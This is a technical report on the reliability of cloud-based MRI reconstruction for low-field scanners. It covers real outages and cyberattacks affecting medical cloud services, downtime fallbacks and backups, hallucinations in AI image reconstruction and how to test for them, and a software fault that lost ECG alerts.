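Most patients lost at least two days of radiotherapy, and some lost more than two weeks. These gaps matter because a tumour can regrow between sessions. Staff also had to work out how much radiation each patient had already received, using doctors' weekly notes, other notes and a planning spreadsheet. Elekta later sent the department a table of the doses delivered so far, extracted from its cloud. The table had last been updated within three minutes of the attack. If the department had saved that table on its own computer every evening, it would have had the dose records on the first day.

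### Two accounts of the LIFENET outage

LIFENET, a cloud service from the US medical equipment maker Stryker, sends ECGs from ambulances to hospitals. When an ECG shows a STEMI, a heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked, the hospital can use the time before the patient arrives to prepare the team and the room for reopening the artery.

On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Stryker's internal computers. Cline, in *From medicine to ambulances*, writes that paramedics across Maryland found that day that LIFENET was down. Maryland's emergency medical agency reported that it was "non-functional in most parts of the state", according to Hilco Global's *When the Ambulance Can’t Call Ahead*. In a memo the same day, *LifeNet Software Down* (2026), the McHenry Western Lake County EMS System in Illinois told its crews to suspend all ECG transmissions until further notice.

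Stryker gave a different account in its *Customer Updates* (2026). On 12 March, it wrote that LIFENET was working normally and that the company had verified the flow of customer data. It added that some hospitals and electronic patient record vendors might have paused transmissions themselves.

Both accounts can be true. The security journalist Brian Krebs, posting as briankrebs, wrote that some hospitals had chosen to disconnect from Stryker's online services to reduce their risk, and that Maryland was asking those hospitals to take descriptions of ECGs by telephone. LIFENET's servers could then have been running while paramedics were unable to send ECGs to those hospitals. None of these accounts shows how many transmissions failed because hospitals had disconnected and how many, if any, failed because of a fault at Stryker.

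On 20 March, Stryker wrote that its analysis had found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' systems, but the hospitals that disconnected could not have known that on the first day. A clinic should expect to face the same choice about whether to disconnect before the facts are known. It should also expect the maker's availability figures to leave out the hours when customers chose to stay disconnected. *The Stryker cyberattack and what hospitals should be doing* (Southwick, 2026) quotes the American Hospital Association as unaware of any direct disruption to US hospitals by 13 March. None of the accounts describes harm to a patient.

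The Illinois memo told crews to report their own reading of the ECG by radio, call a STEMI alert when the reading justified one, and print the ECG and hand it over on arrival. This fallback was possible because the monitor in the ambulance still recorded and printed the ECG, which paramedics know how to read. A scanner that sends out raw k-space data has no such fallback unless its designer builds one in, because nobody can read that data directly.

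### Cloud outages and hospitals from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Hospitals in several countries postponed operations and appointments. The update arrived over the internet and crashed hospitals' own machines, so owning a server would not have protected a hospital that ran the same software on it.

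Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists hospitals among the customers affected when Google's London region failed on 20 October 2026. An underground cable fault cut main power to one of the region's three zones, which are separate groups of equipment meant to fail independently. A configuration error delayed the return of power, and problems lasted about six hours. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) puts the start at just after 7 a.m. London time. Services in the damaged zone were unavailable, and some elsewhere in the region had errors.

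Almost six hours into the outage, Google was restoring jobs that had been running before it began, but warned that customers might not yet be able to start new ones. Tyger's remote reconstruction starts a new container for each scan, so a service like Tyger might still have been unable to process scans after a service that keeps one program running all day had recovered.

In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Drone activity disrupted them again weeks later, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. A second zone in the same city, or a second region in the same conflict area, would have been a poor backup. In November, a Microsoft outage lasting more than 24 hours affected Outlook, Teams and dozens of other services. Haranas attributes it to a network upgrade and a hidden software bug. A clinic that plans to contact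 staff through Teams when a scanner's server fails should have a second way to reach them.

Most failures have ordinary causes. In a survey of large companies by the software firm Splunk, problems with networks and the IT environment accounted for 43% of downtime and security incidents for about 30%, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026).

These reports include little about what happened to patients. The best evidence on harm comes from attacks on whole hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. One found that deaths among hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down. Another looked at people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who went to hospitals near the one under attack. The share who survived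 with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

An attack may disable a hospital's records, laboratory and telephones together, so these figures greatly overstate the effect of losing one imaging service. Some cases are more comparable, such as the failures of cloud platforms for chemotherapy that forced doctors to reconstruct doses from memory. The review also shows that patients with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury have the least time to wait for a fallback.

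### Are central servers better run?

Defenders of remote processing argue that a clinic is more likely to lose its own server than one in a professional data centre. A cloud provider has engineers on duty all night, spare machines and several power supplies, while a small clinic may have one technician or none. Two hospital incidents in 2026 offer evidence for this. In October, a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, sent critical patients elsewhere and worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network after an attack (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). A month earlier, an outage at a Missouri hospital disrupted records, image transfers and the routing of emergency patients (DysruptionHub, *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital*, 2026).

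Pinkham and colleagues also describe two departments that kept Mosaiq on local servers and lost it when attackers got into their hospitals' networks. The smaller one, which treated about 20 patients a day, had a clean backup from the night before and resumed treatment after two days. But a shortage of IT staff delayed the repair of its planning server, and a few patients started treatment two weeks late. The larger hospital had more than 1,300 servers encrypted. It needed 9 days to get a working record-and-verify system for its first machine and 22 days for all of them, about as long as the department that had depended on Elekta's cloud.

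The three cases suggest that recovery depends on who holds a clean copy of the data and whether they can install it. The small department could restore its own backup as soon as it was ready, while the cloud customer had to wait for Elekta and eventually stopped waiting. Three cases are too few to show which arrangement fails more often.

Central failures also affect many hospitals at once. A clinic whose own server breaks can send its urgent patients to a nearby clinic, but not if both rely on the same cloud service and it fails. Each clinic is then one of perhaps 170 customers asking for the same repair.

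The clinic should compare a local server with the whole remote chain, because a data centre is no use when the clinic can't reach it. With the illustrative values above, the internet, cloud region and application together cause about 135 hours of downtime a year, or five and a half days. A local server is more reliable if repairs keep it out of action for less time than that. Suppose its GPU fails once in five years. If a supplier replaces it within a week, the average downtime is about a day and a half per year, so the local server is more reliable. If the part takes six weeks to arrive, as it might in Mbarara, the average rises to more than eight days, and the remote service is more reliable.

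If the two fail independently, having both would limit the clinic's downtime to about three hours a year, excluding power cuts, even with the six-week repair.

### What the scanner can do alone

The simplest fallback is a basic image computed on the scanner's own computer, such as the one MaRGE shows for most scans. It is often enough for checking movement and position. The maker should determine, for each type of scan, whether a doctor can also use it for diagnosis. The image should be labelled as uncorrected for distortion, because a misplaced edge can look like normal anatomy.

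MaRGE does not reconstruct radial scans on the local computer. When the link is down, the clinic can postpone them and run scans that sample on a regular grid, which the local computer can reconstruct. A designer could also add a faster, rougher method that moves the radial samples onto a regular grid and applies an ordinary Fourier transform. Guallart-Naval and colleagues tested only the slow, accurate method, so someone would have to check how good the rougher images are.

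Stryker's surgical robot, Mako, is a commercial example of the same idea. During the March attack, Stryker told customers that its staff could work without a network connection by planning total and partial knee operations on the robot itself or carrying in a disc.

Storing the raw data lets the clinic ask for the full result later. An operator can send it to Tyger from MaRGE's window for stored scans. Ten brain scans a day at 32 MB each take up less than 10 GB a month, which fits on a memory stick. After a three-day outage, the clinic could upload the 30 waiting scans over 4G in about ten minutes, and the server would need about 40 minutes more to process them. A hospital scanner that produces 200 GB a day would fill a 4 TB disk in 20 days. On a 20 Mbit/s link, each day's data takes about 22 hours to upload, leaving only about two hours a day for the backlog. If the scanner stayed in daily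 use, clearing the backlog from a three-day outage would take more than five weeks.

The clinic must store the configuration file and any field map with the raw data, because the server needs them too. Each scan needs a unique number so that a result arriving three days late reaches the right patient's record and a scan sent twice does not appear as two examinations. The software should send urgent cases before older ones.

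### A second server that does not copy the fault

A maker can run its application in two cloud regions and switch to the other when one fails. This protects against a power fault like the one in London, but not against a broken connection at the clinic. It may not help with a bug either, because both regions normally run the same software. The maker also needs to reserve machines in the second region, because many other customers will try to move there at the same time. If the second region is in another country, different data laws may apply.

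A local GPU server protects against more of these failures if the clinic installs Tyger's containers on it beforehand. A local server that still needs the public registry or a cloud login will stop working when the internet connection fails.

*A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system sold for radiotherapy that continuously copies data to a second server, reproducing every change within moments. Such copying works well when a disk breaks, but if ransomware encrypts the first server, the second may receive the encrypted data too.

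The University of Maryland team therefore keeps two extra computers at each of its five sites. One stays offline except when it briefly connects to collect the records of patients under treatment. It collects all of these records once a night and the day's treatments once an hour. It compares each night's files with earlier ones and warns staff about changes, which may be the first sign of an attack. The other computer holds a complete copy of the record-and-verify system, without patient records, and stays switched off in a secure place. In an attack, staff load the saved records onto it and connect it to the treatment machines.

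In a drill, the department could resume treating the first patients after about two hours. Zhang and colleagues put the time to transfer and check each patient's data at about 20 to 25 minutes, so one person would need 17 to 21 hours for the roughly 50 patients at each site. Allowing for the time needed to recognise an attack, the team expects to resume treatments within 24 hours.

*Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* (Pijanowski, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter backup system. The program copies treatment records to a separate archive every ten minutes and produces a nightly list of current patients, with the number of sessions each has had and still needs. Staff can open the list in any text viewer if Microsoft Office is down. The program also found 322 treatment plans that were missing from the archive because of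 human error. Without it, the department might not have discovered those gaps until an attack. The archive is still on the hospital's network, though behind its own firewall, and Pijanowski and colleagues plan to add an offline copy.

### Telling staff, writing it down and practising

Staff can start a fallback only if they know that no result is coming. A brain scan sent over 4G should return in about 100 seconds, so the scanner could show a warning after five minutes. The warning should identify which part has failed, because staff need to respond differently to "no internet connection" and "server busy, 12 scans ahead of yours". The failed part can be hard to identify. In February 2026, a faulty clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare made some customers' services unreachable for six hours, and many people could not tell that Cloudflare was the cause, according to Haranas.

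The most dangerous fault produces no message, as in the failure of Philips's ECG service described in the section on server changes. Both radiotherapy teams guard against this with a daily email from the backup program, so staff know something is wrong if no email arrives. An imaging clinic could send a small test file to the server each morning before the first patient and check that an image comes back.

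A written downtime procedure should fit on one page and hang beside the scanner. For a low-field scanner it would cover:

- which scans can continue with a local image only, and which must wait
- how long to keep a patient waiting before sending them home or elsewhere
- which hospital takes urgent cases, with a telephone number
- who sends the stored scans when the link returns, and who calls the patients

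The page has to be on paper. In the larger of the two hospitals with local Mosaiq servers, the attack left staff without the schedule, the patients' contact details, the telephones and the shared drive that held the department's procedures. They did not know which patients to call and had no easy way to call them. Pinkham and colleagues recommend keeping essential paper records, defining roles in advance and ranking systems in the order they should be restored.

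The clinic also needs a list of everything that depends on each supplier. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Fight Comes to Our Shores*, a hospital official says that after the Stryker attack, looking for the company's logo was not enough to find the affected products, and that dozens of other firms may supply the same hospital.

Pinkham and colleagues suggest a yearly drill in which a department simulates the loss of its systems. A clinic whose scanner relies on a remote server could do this by unplugging the router while scanning a phantom on a quiet afternoon. Staff would time how long they took to notice the failure and to get a usable local image, then check whether every stored scan came back under the right name.

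The return to normal is also worth practicing. The department that lost access to Elekta's cloud ran two recording systems side by side for weeks because its staff were too tired to re-enter everything. In the larger hospital with its own servers, three patients received one session too many or too few because of lost data, and staff found the errors only after restoring the old system.

### When the service ends for good

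A manufacturer can go bankrupt, withdraw a product or raise its price beyond what a clinic can pay. Backup servers in a second cloud region do not protect the clinic from these events, because they run the same application under the same contract.

The low-field MRI work depends on cloud access that could end. Guallart-Naval and colleagues used Microsoft's cloud, through its Tyger Technology Evaluation Program, to send the test files from Mbarara to France and to run the Valencia reconstructions. The programme gave them a data-centre GPU and the trained noise-removal network, but an evaluation programme does not commit Microsoft to serving patients for ten years. If the access ended and the Mbarara team could not afford a subscription, the scanner could still produce ordinary Fourier images, but with the distortion that the server now corrects.

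If the Mbarara team lost access to the remote server, someone with a GPU and the skill to set up the software could run the same processing locally. The code for MaRGE and Tyger is open, and the programs for distortion correction, radial scans and noise removal are available to download. The team should download copies of these programs now, since the registry that holds them could also disappear.

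A buyer of a closed product has no such option unless the contract provides one. If the maker of a cloud-only X-ray system shuts down, the clinic loses its images for good, even though the X-ray tube and detector still work. Before signing, the buyer should ask for enough notice to choose, install and test a replacement, which is more realistically a year than a month. The department that left Elekta's cloud needed 20 days to connect all its machines to a local server, even with staff working long hours and the maker available to help.

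The buyer should also ask for the raw data and results in open formats, and for a version of the software that the clinic may install on its own server if the service ends and the device rules allow it. An independent party should hold a copy of that version from the start, with instructions to release it if the maker fails, because a bankrupt company cannot keep a promise to deliver it later.

These terms help even if the maker stays in business. If the cloud provider raises its price, a clinic whose scanner works with only that company's server has to pay or stop scanning. A provider that knows the clinic could switch to a $6,000 workstation has a reason to limit the increase.

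## Testing whether the returned image is true to the patient

A wrong image is harder for staff to notice than one that is missing because the connection failed, especially if the wrong image looks sharper than the one the scanner computed itself. AI reconstruction can add a nonexistent blood vessel or smooth away a real lesion. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, defines hallucinations as false, realistic-looking features that are absent from the actual data. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by FDA scientists, also includes the removal of real structures.

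### What the measurements leave open

When a scan is incomplete, reconstruction software weighs an image's fit to the raw data against how probable it looks. With a weight λ on the second aim, the task is to

minimise ‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

R is the prior, whether someone wrote it by hand or a network learned it, and a larger λ gives it more influence.

Suppose an image has four points in a row with true values 2, 2, 6 and 2, where the 6 is a lesion. A full scan takes four samples. A scan at double speed takes every other sample, and from those two the software can work out only that the first and third points add up to 8, and the second and fourth to 4. These images all fit the data perfectly:

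| Image | What a doctor would see | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 2 | The lesion in its true place | 48 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | The lesion in the wrong place | 48 |
| 4, 2, 4, 2 | Two faint lesions | 40 |

The first term of the formula is zero for all three images, so the choice depends only on R. If R is the sum of the squared values, a common hand-written choice, the software selects the image with two faint lesions. A network trained on patients with lesions at the first point would probably return the second image. Hospital scanners reduce this ambiguity by receiving the signal with several coils, each of which weights the points differently, but the ambiguity returns as they skip more samples. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that hallucinations become more likely as scanners collect less data.

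*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the error in a reconstructed image. If two different images fit the same data, any single reconstruction must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. Better training cannot remove this error, because it can teach a network which image is more common but not which one belongs to the patient in the scanner.

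Noise lets the prior override even what the scanner did measure. Suppose the scanner measures a point as 6, while the prior expects 2, so that R(x) = (x − 2)². The best compromise is

x = (6 + 2λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the software returns 4, and the lesion loses half its contrast. With λ = 3 it returns 3. A large λ makes sense for a noisy scanner, where a 6 may well be due to noise, but it also erases more real lesions. Losing real lesions is the main danger at low field, where scanners often take most of the samples but record them with a lot of noise.

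Iagaru and colleagues demonstrated the effect with blurred pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the same type of network at three noise levels, omitting the digits 1, 3 and 4 each time. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test pictures almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. With noise, it produced false digits, and more of them at the higher noise level.

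### Early warnings from 2019 and 2020

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They ran the same data through older methods that don't use neural networks, to check that any failure came from the network rather than the scan.

In one test, a program searched for the tiny change to an image that would most disturb the reconstruction. Almost invisible changes produced severe false features in several networks' reconstructions but hardly affected the older methods. In another test, the team added playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A CT network trained only on images of ellipses lost all of them, and one MRI network blurred them badly. Another MRI network, Deep MRI, preserved the symbols well although it had failed the first test, so passing one test is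 little evidence that a network will pass the other.

The team also gave the networks more samples than they had been trained with. More data should improve an image, but three of the five networks that could accept the extra samples produced worse images. A clinic could trigger this fault by choosing a slower scan that collects more samples.

The first test was a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary noise causes such errors. The fastMRI challenge came closer to normal use. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, discarded three quarters or seven eighths of the samples from complete brain scans and asked eight groups to reconstruct the images. They ranked the entries by SSIM, a score of similarity to the complete scan that is 1 for identical images. Six radiologists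 then compared the three best entries in each category with the complete scans.

With a quarter of the samples, the leading entries had SSIM scores of about 0.96, and the radiologists often saw little difference between them. But one entry drew a false vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. With an eighth of the samples, another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some networks turned an abnormality into a normal-looking fold or vessel, which is particularly dangerous because nothing prompts the doctor to look again. These images still had high SSIM scores. The radiologists could recognise the errors because they could compare each image with the complete scan, which a doctor in a clinic would not have.

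AIRS Medical, which makes SwiftMR, won every category. Several radiologists said none of the entries made from an eighth of the samples would be acceptable.

### How often errors occur, and how well software finds them

Hospitals now use commercial AI reconstruction every day, and recent studies disagree about how often it causes visible errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study by Hakim and colleagues that tested Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product, on shortened brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the shortened sequences. In two patients, bright spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. The 84.8% figure covers new artefacts of every kind, so it is not a rate of wrong diagnoses, but it does show that local faults can be frequent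 even when overall image quality is rated well.

*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, a 2025 comparison of AI and conventional scans, is more reassuring. The people who read the scans had no clear preference between the two on artefacts, although the AI images showed vertical banding that the conventional ones did not. The researchers saw no clear case where the AI images hid disease, but some of their colleagues still prefer to run both AI and conventional sequences.

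However, the readers in that comparison hardly agreed with each other. An abstract on the research site Synapse reports their agreement as 0.06 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The abstract presents this inconsistency as a sign that the two kinds of image are equivalent, but readers who disagree this much might also miss a real difference.

Iagaru and colleagues tested what a network can miss by adding details to real brain scans that barely changed the measurements. A U-Net, a standard type of image network, reconstructed the scans from about an eighth of the samples. It returned almost the same image with and without a cyst, and it also lost added blood vessels. A larger mass clearly changed the measurements, so an image without it would have contradicted the data. The test used one combined coil image instead of separate coils, which makes reconstruction harder than in most hospital scans.

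Kc and colleagues tried to find hallucinations automatically. Their program cuts the AI image and a trusted reference into small patches and checks how well each pair agrees at different levels of detail. It flags a patch if the pair stops agreeing at a fairly coarse level of detail. Small patches matter because a score for the whole image averages out local errors.

A program that flags suspect patches in processed images was tested on 188 CT slices from one patient, using a network trained to sharpen low-resolution images. The scanner's software had applied different filters to produce two versions of the same scan, one smooth like the training images and one sharp. The program flagged 451 of 12,032 patches in the smooth version and 787 in the sharp one, so changing only the filter raised the count by about 75%. A flagged patch is not necessarily an error, and the program also missed several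 obvious errors, though it caught them in neighbouring slices. A larger limitation is that the program needs a trusted reference, which a clinic lacks for most patients.

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, propose a way to mark the regions where a network is prone to hallucinate. Doctors can use these warnings to decide where to look closely, but not to establish whether a particular spot is real. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, found that recent generative models still hallucinate after small, noise-like changes to their input, and that the usual quality scores do not reliably detect these hallucinations. Recent models therefore still have the weakness that Antun and colleagues described in 2019.

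### SNRAware, from hospital hearts to low-field brains

SNRAware, the noise-removal method on the Valencia scanner, shows how much the data a network processes can differ from the data it was trained on. In *SNRAware*, Xue, Hooper and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 96,605 series of heart images from 7,590 patients, all scanned at 3 tesla. They added artificial noise to clean images and taught the networks to remove it.

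Each network also received information about the noise. Before a scan, the scanner records briefly with its radio transmitter off, so that the coils pick up only noise. The software uses this recording to scale the data so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The network also receives a map of where reconstruction has amplified the noise. The best network scored an SSIM of 0.70 on 3,000 test series with this information, while the version trained without it scored 0.38. The noise recording must therefore reach the server with the scan.

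The evidence is weaker outside the training conditions. The team tested ten fast heart scans, ten scans of contrast agent passing through the heart, one brain scan and one spine scan, all at 1.5 tesla. They had no clean images to compare these with. For the heart scans, they added fresh noise to the data 64 times, ran the network each time and measured how much the output varied. By this measure, contrast relative to noise improved by a factor of 6.5 in the fast heart scans. But the measure rewards consistency, so a network that erased the same lesion every time would still score very well. Xue and colleagues call for more evaluation on other contrasts, resolutions and parts of the body.

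The Valencia scanner's 90 mT field is about one thirty-third as strong as the field in the scans used to train SNRAware. Guallart-Naval and colleagues applied SNRAware, without any training on low-field data, to the scanner's images of a phantom, one volunteer's knee and two volunteers' brains, and the images became visibly cleaner. They did not scan patients with known disease, compare the results with a high-field scan or ask radiologists for a diagnosis.

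The method could reasonably be expected to transfer, because the network learns what noise looks like as well as what hearts look like, and the scaling makes noise from different scanners more alike. The single brain and spine scans at 1.5 tesla are weak evidence for this. However, low-field scanners also pick up interference from mains power and nearby equipment. Before the Mbarara scanner's upgrade, its noise changed strongly even from one scan to the next, according to Guallart-Naval and colleagues. If the noise doubles after the calibration recording, the network could treat some of it as small structures. A real lesion may disappear if the noise halves, because it enters the network at half its proper strength.

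The knee image had pixels 0.3 mm wide, which the Valencia team compares with resolutions routinely used at 3 tesla. But pixel width is a scan setting, so only a test object with details 0.3 mm wide could show whether details that small remain visible after noise removal.

### What distance adds

All of these errors could also occur on a GPU beside the scanner, but sending the data to a remote server creates further ways to get a wrong image.

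A file can arrive incomplete. If a server accepted a file with a tenth of the readouts missing and a neural network filled the gap with plausible anatomy, the error would be worse than the complete failure of the 3G upload from Uganda through Spain, because it would be harder to notice. Tyger protects the file in transit by resending lost blocks, but a power cut can corrupt a scan before the upload begins. The program on the server should therefore compare the number of readouts it receives with the number the scan should have produced, and reject the file if any are missing.

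Distortion correction depends on a second file, the map of the magnetic field. In Valencia, the team maps the field with a uniform phantom in about ten minutes and saves the map as text. The operator selects this file when switching on the correction. Guallart-Naval and colleagues write that a clinic can reuse the map for long periods under stable conditions. But permanent magnets weaken as they warm up, and knocking or moving them can shift their parts. In the Valencia brain scans, a 1 kHz error in the map would misplace tissue by about 5 mm. The server can't detect from the map alone that the field has changed, because an old map is still a valid file. Each map should carry the scanner's serial number, the date and the magnet's temperature, so that the software can reject one that doesn't match.

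A returned image can also be assigned to the wrong patient. Because scanning continues while the server processes an image, one patient's image may arrive when the next patient is already in the scanner. The unique scan number described earlier prevents a mix-up only if every program that handles the image preserves it. Staff can test this by scanning two phantoms of different shapes, registered under different invented names. They delay the first image until the second has arrived, then check which name each is filed under.

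Remote processing also makes it easy to use a model on the wrong scanner. A manufacturer can install a network it has tested on that type of machine, but a remote server accepts data from any scanner whose configuration file names the right container. In the fastMRI challenge, most entries were trained on Siemens data and did worse on GE data, mainly because GE's scanner had removed some extra samples before saving the file. Muckley and colleagues found that this difference alone could lower SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusted for it. A shared file format doesn't solve the problem, because two valid files can hold differently prepared data. The server should keep a list of the scanners and scan types on which each model has passed testing, and refuse data from any others.

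The clinic may also have no second image to compare with the server's. An operator who has the plain Fourier image as well can see when a spot appears in only one of the two, but nobody at the scanner could have made that comparison for the radial knee scan.

### Phantoms, repeats and planted lesions

A clinic should test each processing pipeline separately, because noise removal and distortion correction fail in different ways. The cheapest test is to scan a phantom of known dimensions in several positions, measure distances near the centre and near the edges, and compare them with the true values. Guallart-Naval and colleagues laid the phantom's known outline over their corrected image and found a close match, but they give no figure for the remaining error, which a clinic needs to know in millimetres.

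Phantoms reveal distortion, errors in the field map and lost sharpness. Kc and colleagues point out that phantoms are poor at revealing hallucinations, because they usually contain simple discs, wires or bars on an even background, and a network's behaviour on these shapes doesn't predict its behaviour on images of a brain.

Repeated scans measure how stable the result is. Staff scan a phantom twice, then a volunteer twice, and subtract one image in each pair from the other. Features that appear in only one image of a pair are not anatomy. Another version needs only one stored scan, which is processed many times with a little noise added, as Xue and colleagues did. At 84 seconds each, 64 runs take about an hour and a half. Neither version can detect an error that occurs every time.

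A clinic can test the server's image by comparing it with the plain reconstruction of the same data, before any distortion correction shifts the tissue in the image. If the server's neural network has removed only noise, the difference between the two images should look like noise. A recognisable shape in the difference means that the network has removed or added structure.

The size of the patch matters. The Valencia brain images had about 672,000 points. Suppose the network erases a lesion that covers ten of them and stands out by three times the noise. The average squared difference over the whole image then rises by

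10 × 3² / 672,000 ≈ 0.00013

where noise alone contributes about 1 and varies by more than 0.001 from scan to scan. No overall score would show the loss. Averaged over just those ten points, however, the lesion leaves a difference of 3, compared with about 0.3 for noise. If the software flags every ten-point patch that exceeds five times the expected noise, it catches this lesion and raises a false alarm in roughly one scan in 25. That estimate assumes independent noise at neighbouring points, so each clinic should check it on its own phantom.

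This comparison cannot reveal a lesion missing from both images or a detail the scanner never measured. It is also of little use for radial scans until someone provides a simple local reconstruction for them.

Planted lesions bridge the gap between phantoms and patients. If d is a small artificial lesion and A describes the scanner correctly, then

y + Ad

is the data that the scanner would have recorded had the volunteer had that lesion. The maker can plant 200 lesions of different sizes and positions, one at a time, in stored volunteer scans and count how many survive. At 84 seconds each, the server would need less than five hours. The test shows how small and faint a lesion can be before the network erases it. But an artificial lesion may lack the texture and blurred edges of a real one, and an error in A, such as a wrong field map, affects the planted data too.

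### Readers and patients with known disease

Testing whether doctors reach the right diagnosis still requires a study of patients. In a suitable study, researchers would scan people with and without the disease on the low-field scanner, and again on a hospital scanner within a few days. Radiologists would read the unprocessed and processed low-field images in sessions several weeks apart, marking every lesion they saw. A second group would use the hospital scans to decide which marks were right. Researchers would include people without the disease to count lesions that appear in the images but not in the patient.

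Processing can increase the total number of lesions readers find while erasing some they would have found without it. If readers find 40 of 50 lesions in the unprocessed images and 44 in the processed ones, the software may have revealed eight lesions and erased four. If so, the clinic needs to know what those four had in common.

The readers who judge the images should include the people who will act on them. In *Deep learning-based Intraoperative MRI reconstruction*, three specialists judged scans taken of 40 patients during brain surgery. The two neuroradiologists preferred the AI images, but the neurosurgeon, who had looked mainly at how much tumour was left, preferred the conventional ones. The radiologists had paid more attention to image quality. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* examined something closer to the decision a doctor has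 to make, namely how readers perceived remaining tumour in 33 patients scanned within 48 hours of surgery.

If readers miss nothing in n patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 9% for 33 patients, and a clinic would need about 300 patients with no misses to lower it to 1%. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, notes that AI acceleration works with basically all sequences, body regions and diseases, but a reader study tests only those it included. Good results for brain tumours therefore do not justify using the same network to look for a torn knee ligament.

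### Limits that stop an image

A test protects patients only if someone has decided in advance which results are unacceptable. These limits are examples for a low-field brain scanner. The manufacturer should base the actual limits on its own tests and the smallest lesion that matters.

| Check | When | Example limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts in the file | Every scan | Any missing | Send the stored copy again, or repeat the scan |
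| Scan number, scanner and field map | Every scan | Any mismatch | Withhold the result |
| Noise recorded before and after the scan | Every scan | More than 20% apart | Show the image without noise removal |
| Ten-point patches compared with the plain image | Every scan | Five times the expected noise | Mark the place and show both images |
| Distances in a phantom | Monthly, and after moving the magnet | Error above 2 mm | Stop distortion correction and measure a new field map |
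| Planted lesions | Before first use and after every software change | Fewer visible than in the plain image | Do not use the pipeline |
| Reader study | Before use for each type of diagnosis | More missed or invented lesions than with the plain image | Do not use the pipeline for that diagnosis |

The software should apply the limits for individual scans automatically, because a busy operator will be tempted to accept a clean-looking picture. When it rejects a result, it should leave the plain image on the screen, show which check failed and keep the raw data. The operator can then repeat the scan while the patient is still there.

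## Controlling changes made on the server

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Software on a scanner stays the same until someone updates that scanner, but the maker can change software on a server overnight. The clinic's staff may not notice, because the scanner and its buttons look the same.

Software that runs on one central server can be repaired quickly for every clinic. Suppose 500 clinics each do ten scans a day. If each clinic has its own copy of the software, the maker must update 500 computers, and some clinics may wait months for a repair. On a server, one repair corrects the next scan everywhere. But a faulty update also affects every clinic at once. If it spoiled one image in a hundred, it would spoil about 50 images on its first day, and hardly any clinic would see more than one of them. With separate copies, the first clinics to install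 the update could warn the rest.

### Two years of missing ECG events

Philips offers a service for patients who wear a heart monitor outside hospital. The monitor sends ECG recordings to the Monitoring Service Application, a central program from Philips's subsidiary Braemar. The program checks them for abnormal rhythms and passes any it finds to a cardiology technician, who decides what to report to the doctor who ordered the monitoring.

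Between July 2022 and July 2024, some of these events never reached a technician because an analysis step called Secondary Analysis was off, according to the FDA's recall database entry *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The FDA's public notice *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* says the missed events included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers that can be fatal) and heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones. Some met the criteria for alerting the doctor, but no alert went out.

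The FDA knew of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault, and gave the recall its most serious classification. These reports do not prove that earlier alerts would have prevented the harm. The true numbers could also be higher, because doctors could report only the harm they connected with the fault.

No clinic could reasonably have found the fault. Staff know that results are missing during an outage, but here the reports kept arriving, and a report with no serious events looks the same whether the patient had none or the software lost them. The recall entry lists one copy of the software, about 130,000 units in commerce and 41,282 customers. It does not define a unit, but if each was one patient's monitoring period, the average customer had about three. To notice the missing events, a doctor would have needed the original recordings or figures from thousands of other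 patients.

Philips (2025) says it found the problem itself and that no clinic had to return a monitor or update its software. Restoring the analysis step corrected new results for every customer but did not correct reports that doctors had already read. Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. The public announcement followed on 13 January, according to the American College of Cardiology's notice *Philips Corrects Monitoring Service Application For Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry* (2025).

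Each clinic then had to log in to a website, go through its list of affected patients and choose whether Philips should reprocess the old recordings of all, some or none of them. Philips posted either a report of the differences or a notice that nothing had changed. It included any urgent events revealed by reprocessing in that report and did not announce them through the usual urgent channels. The clinics were responsible for telling the patients.

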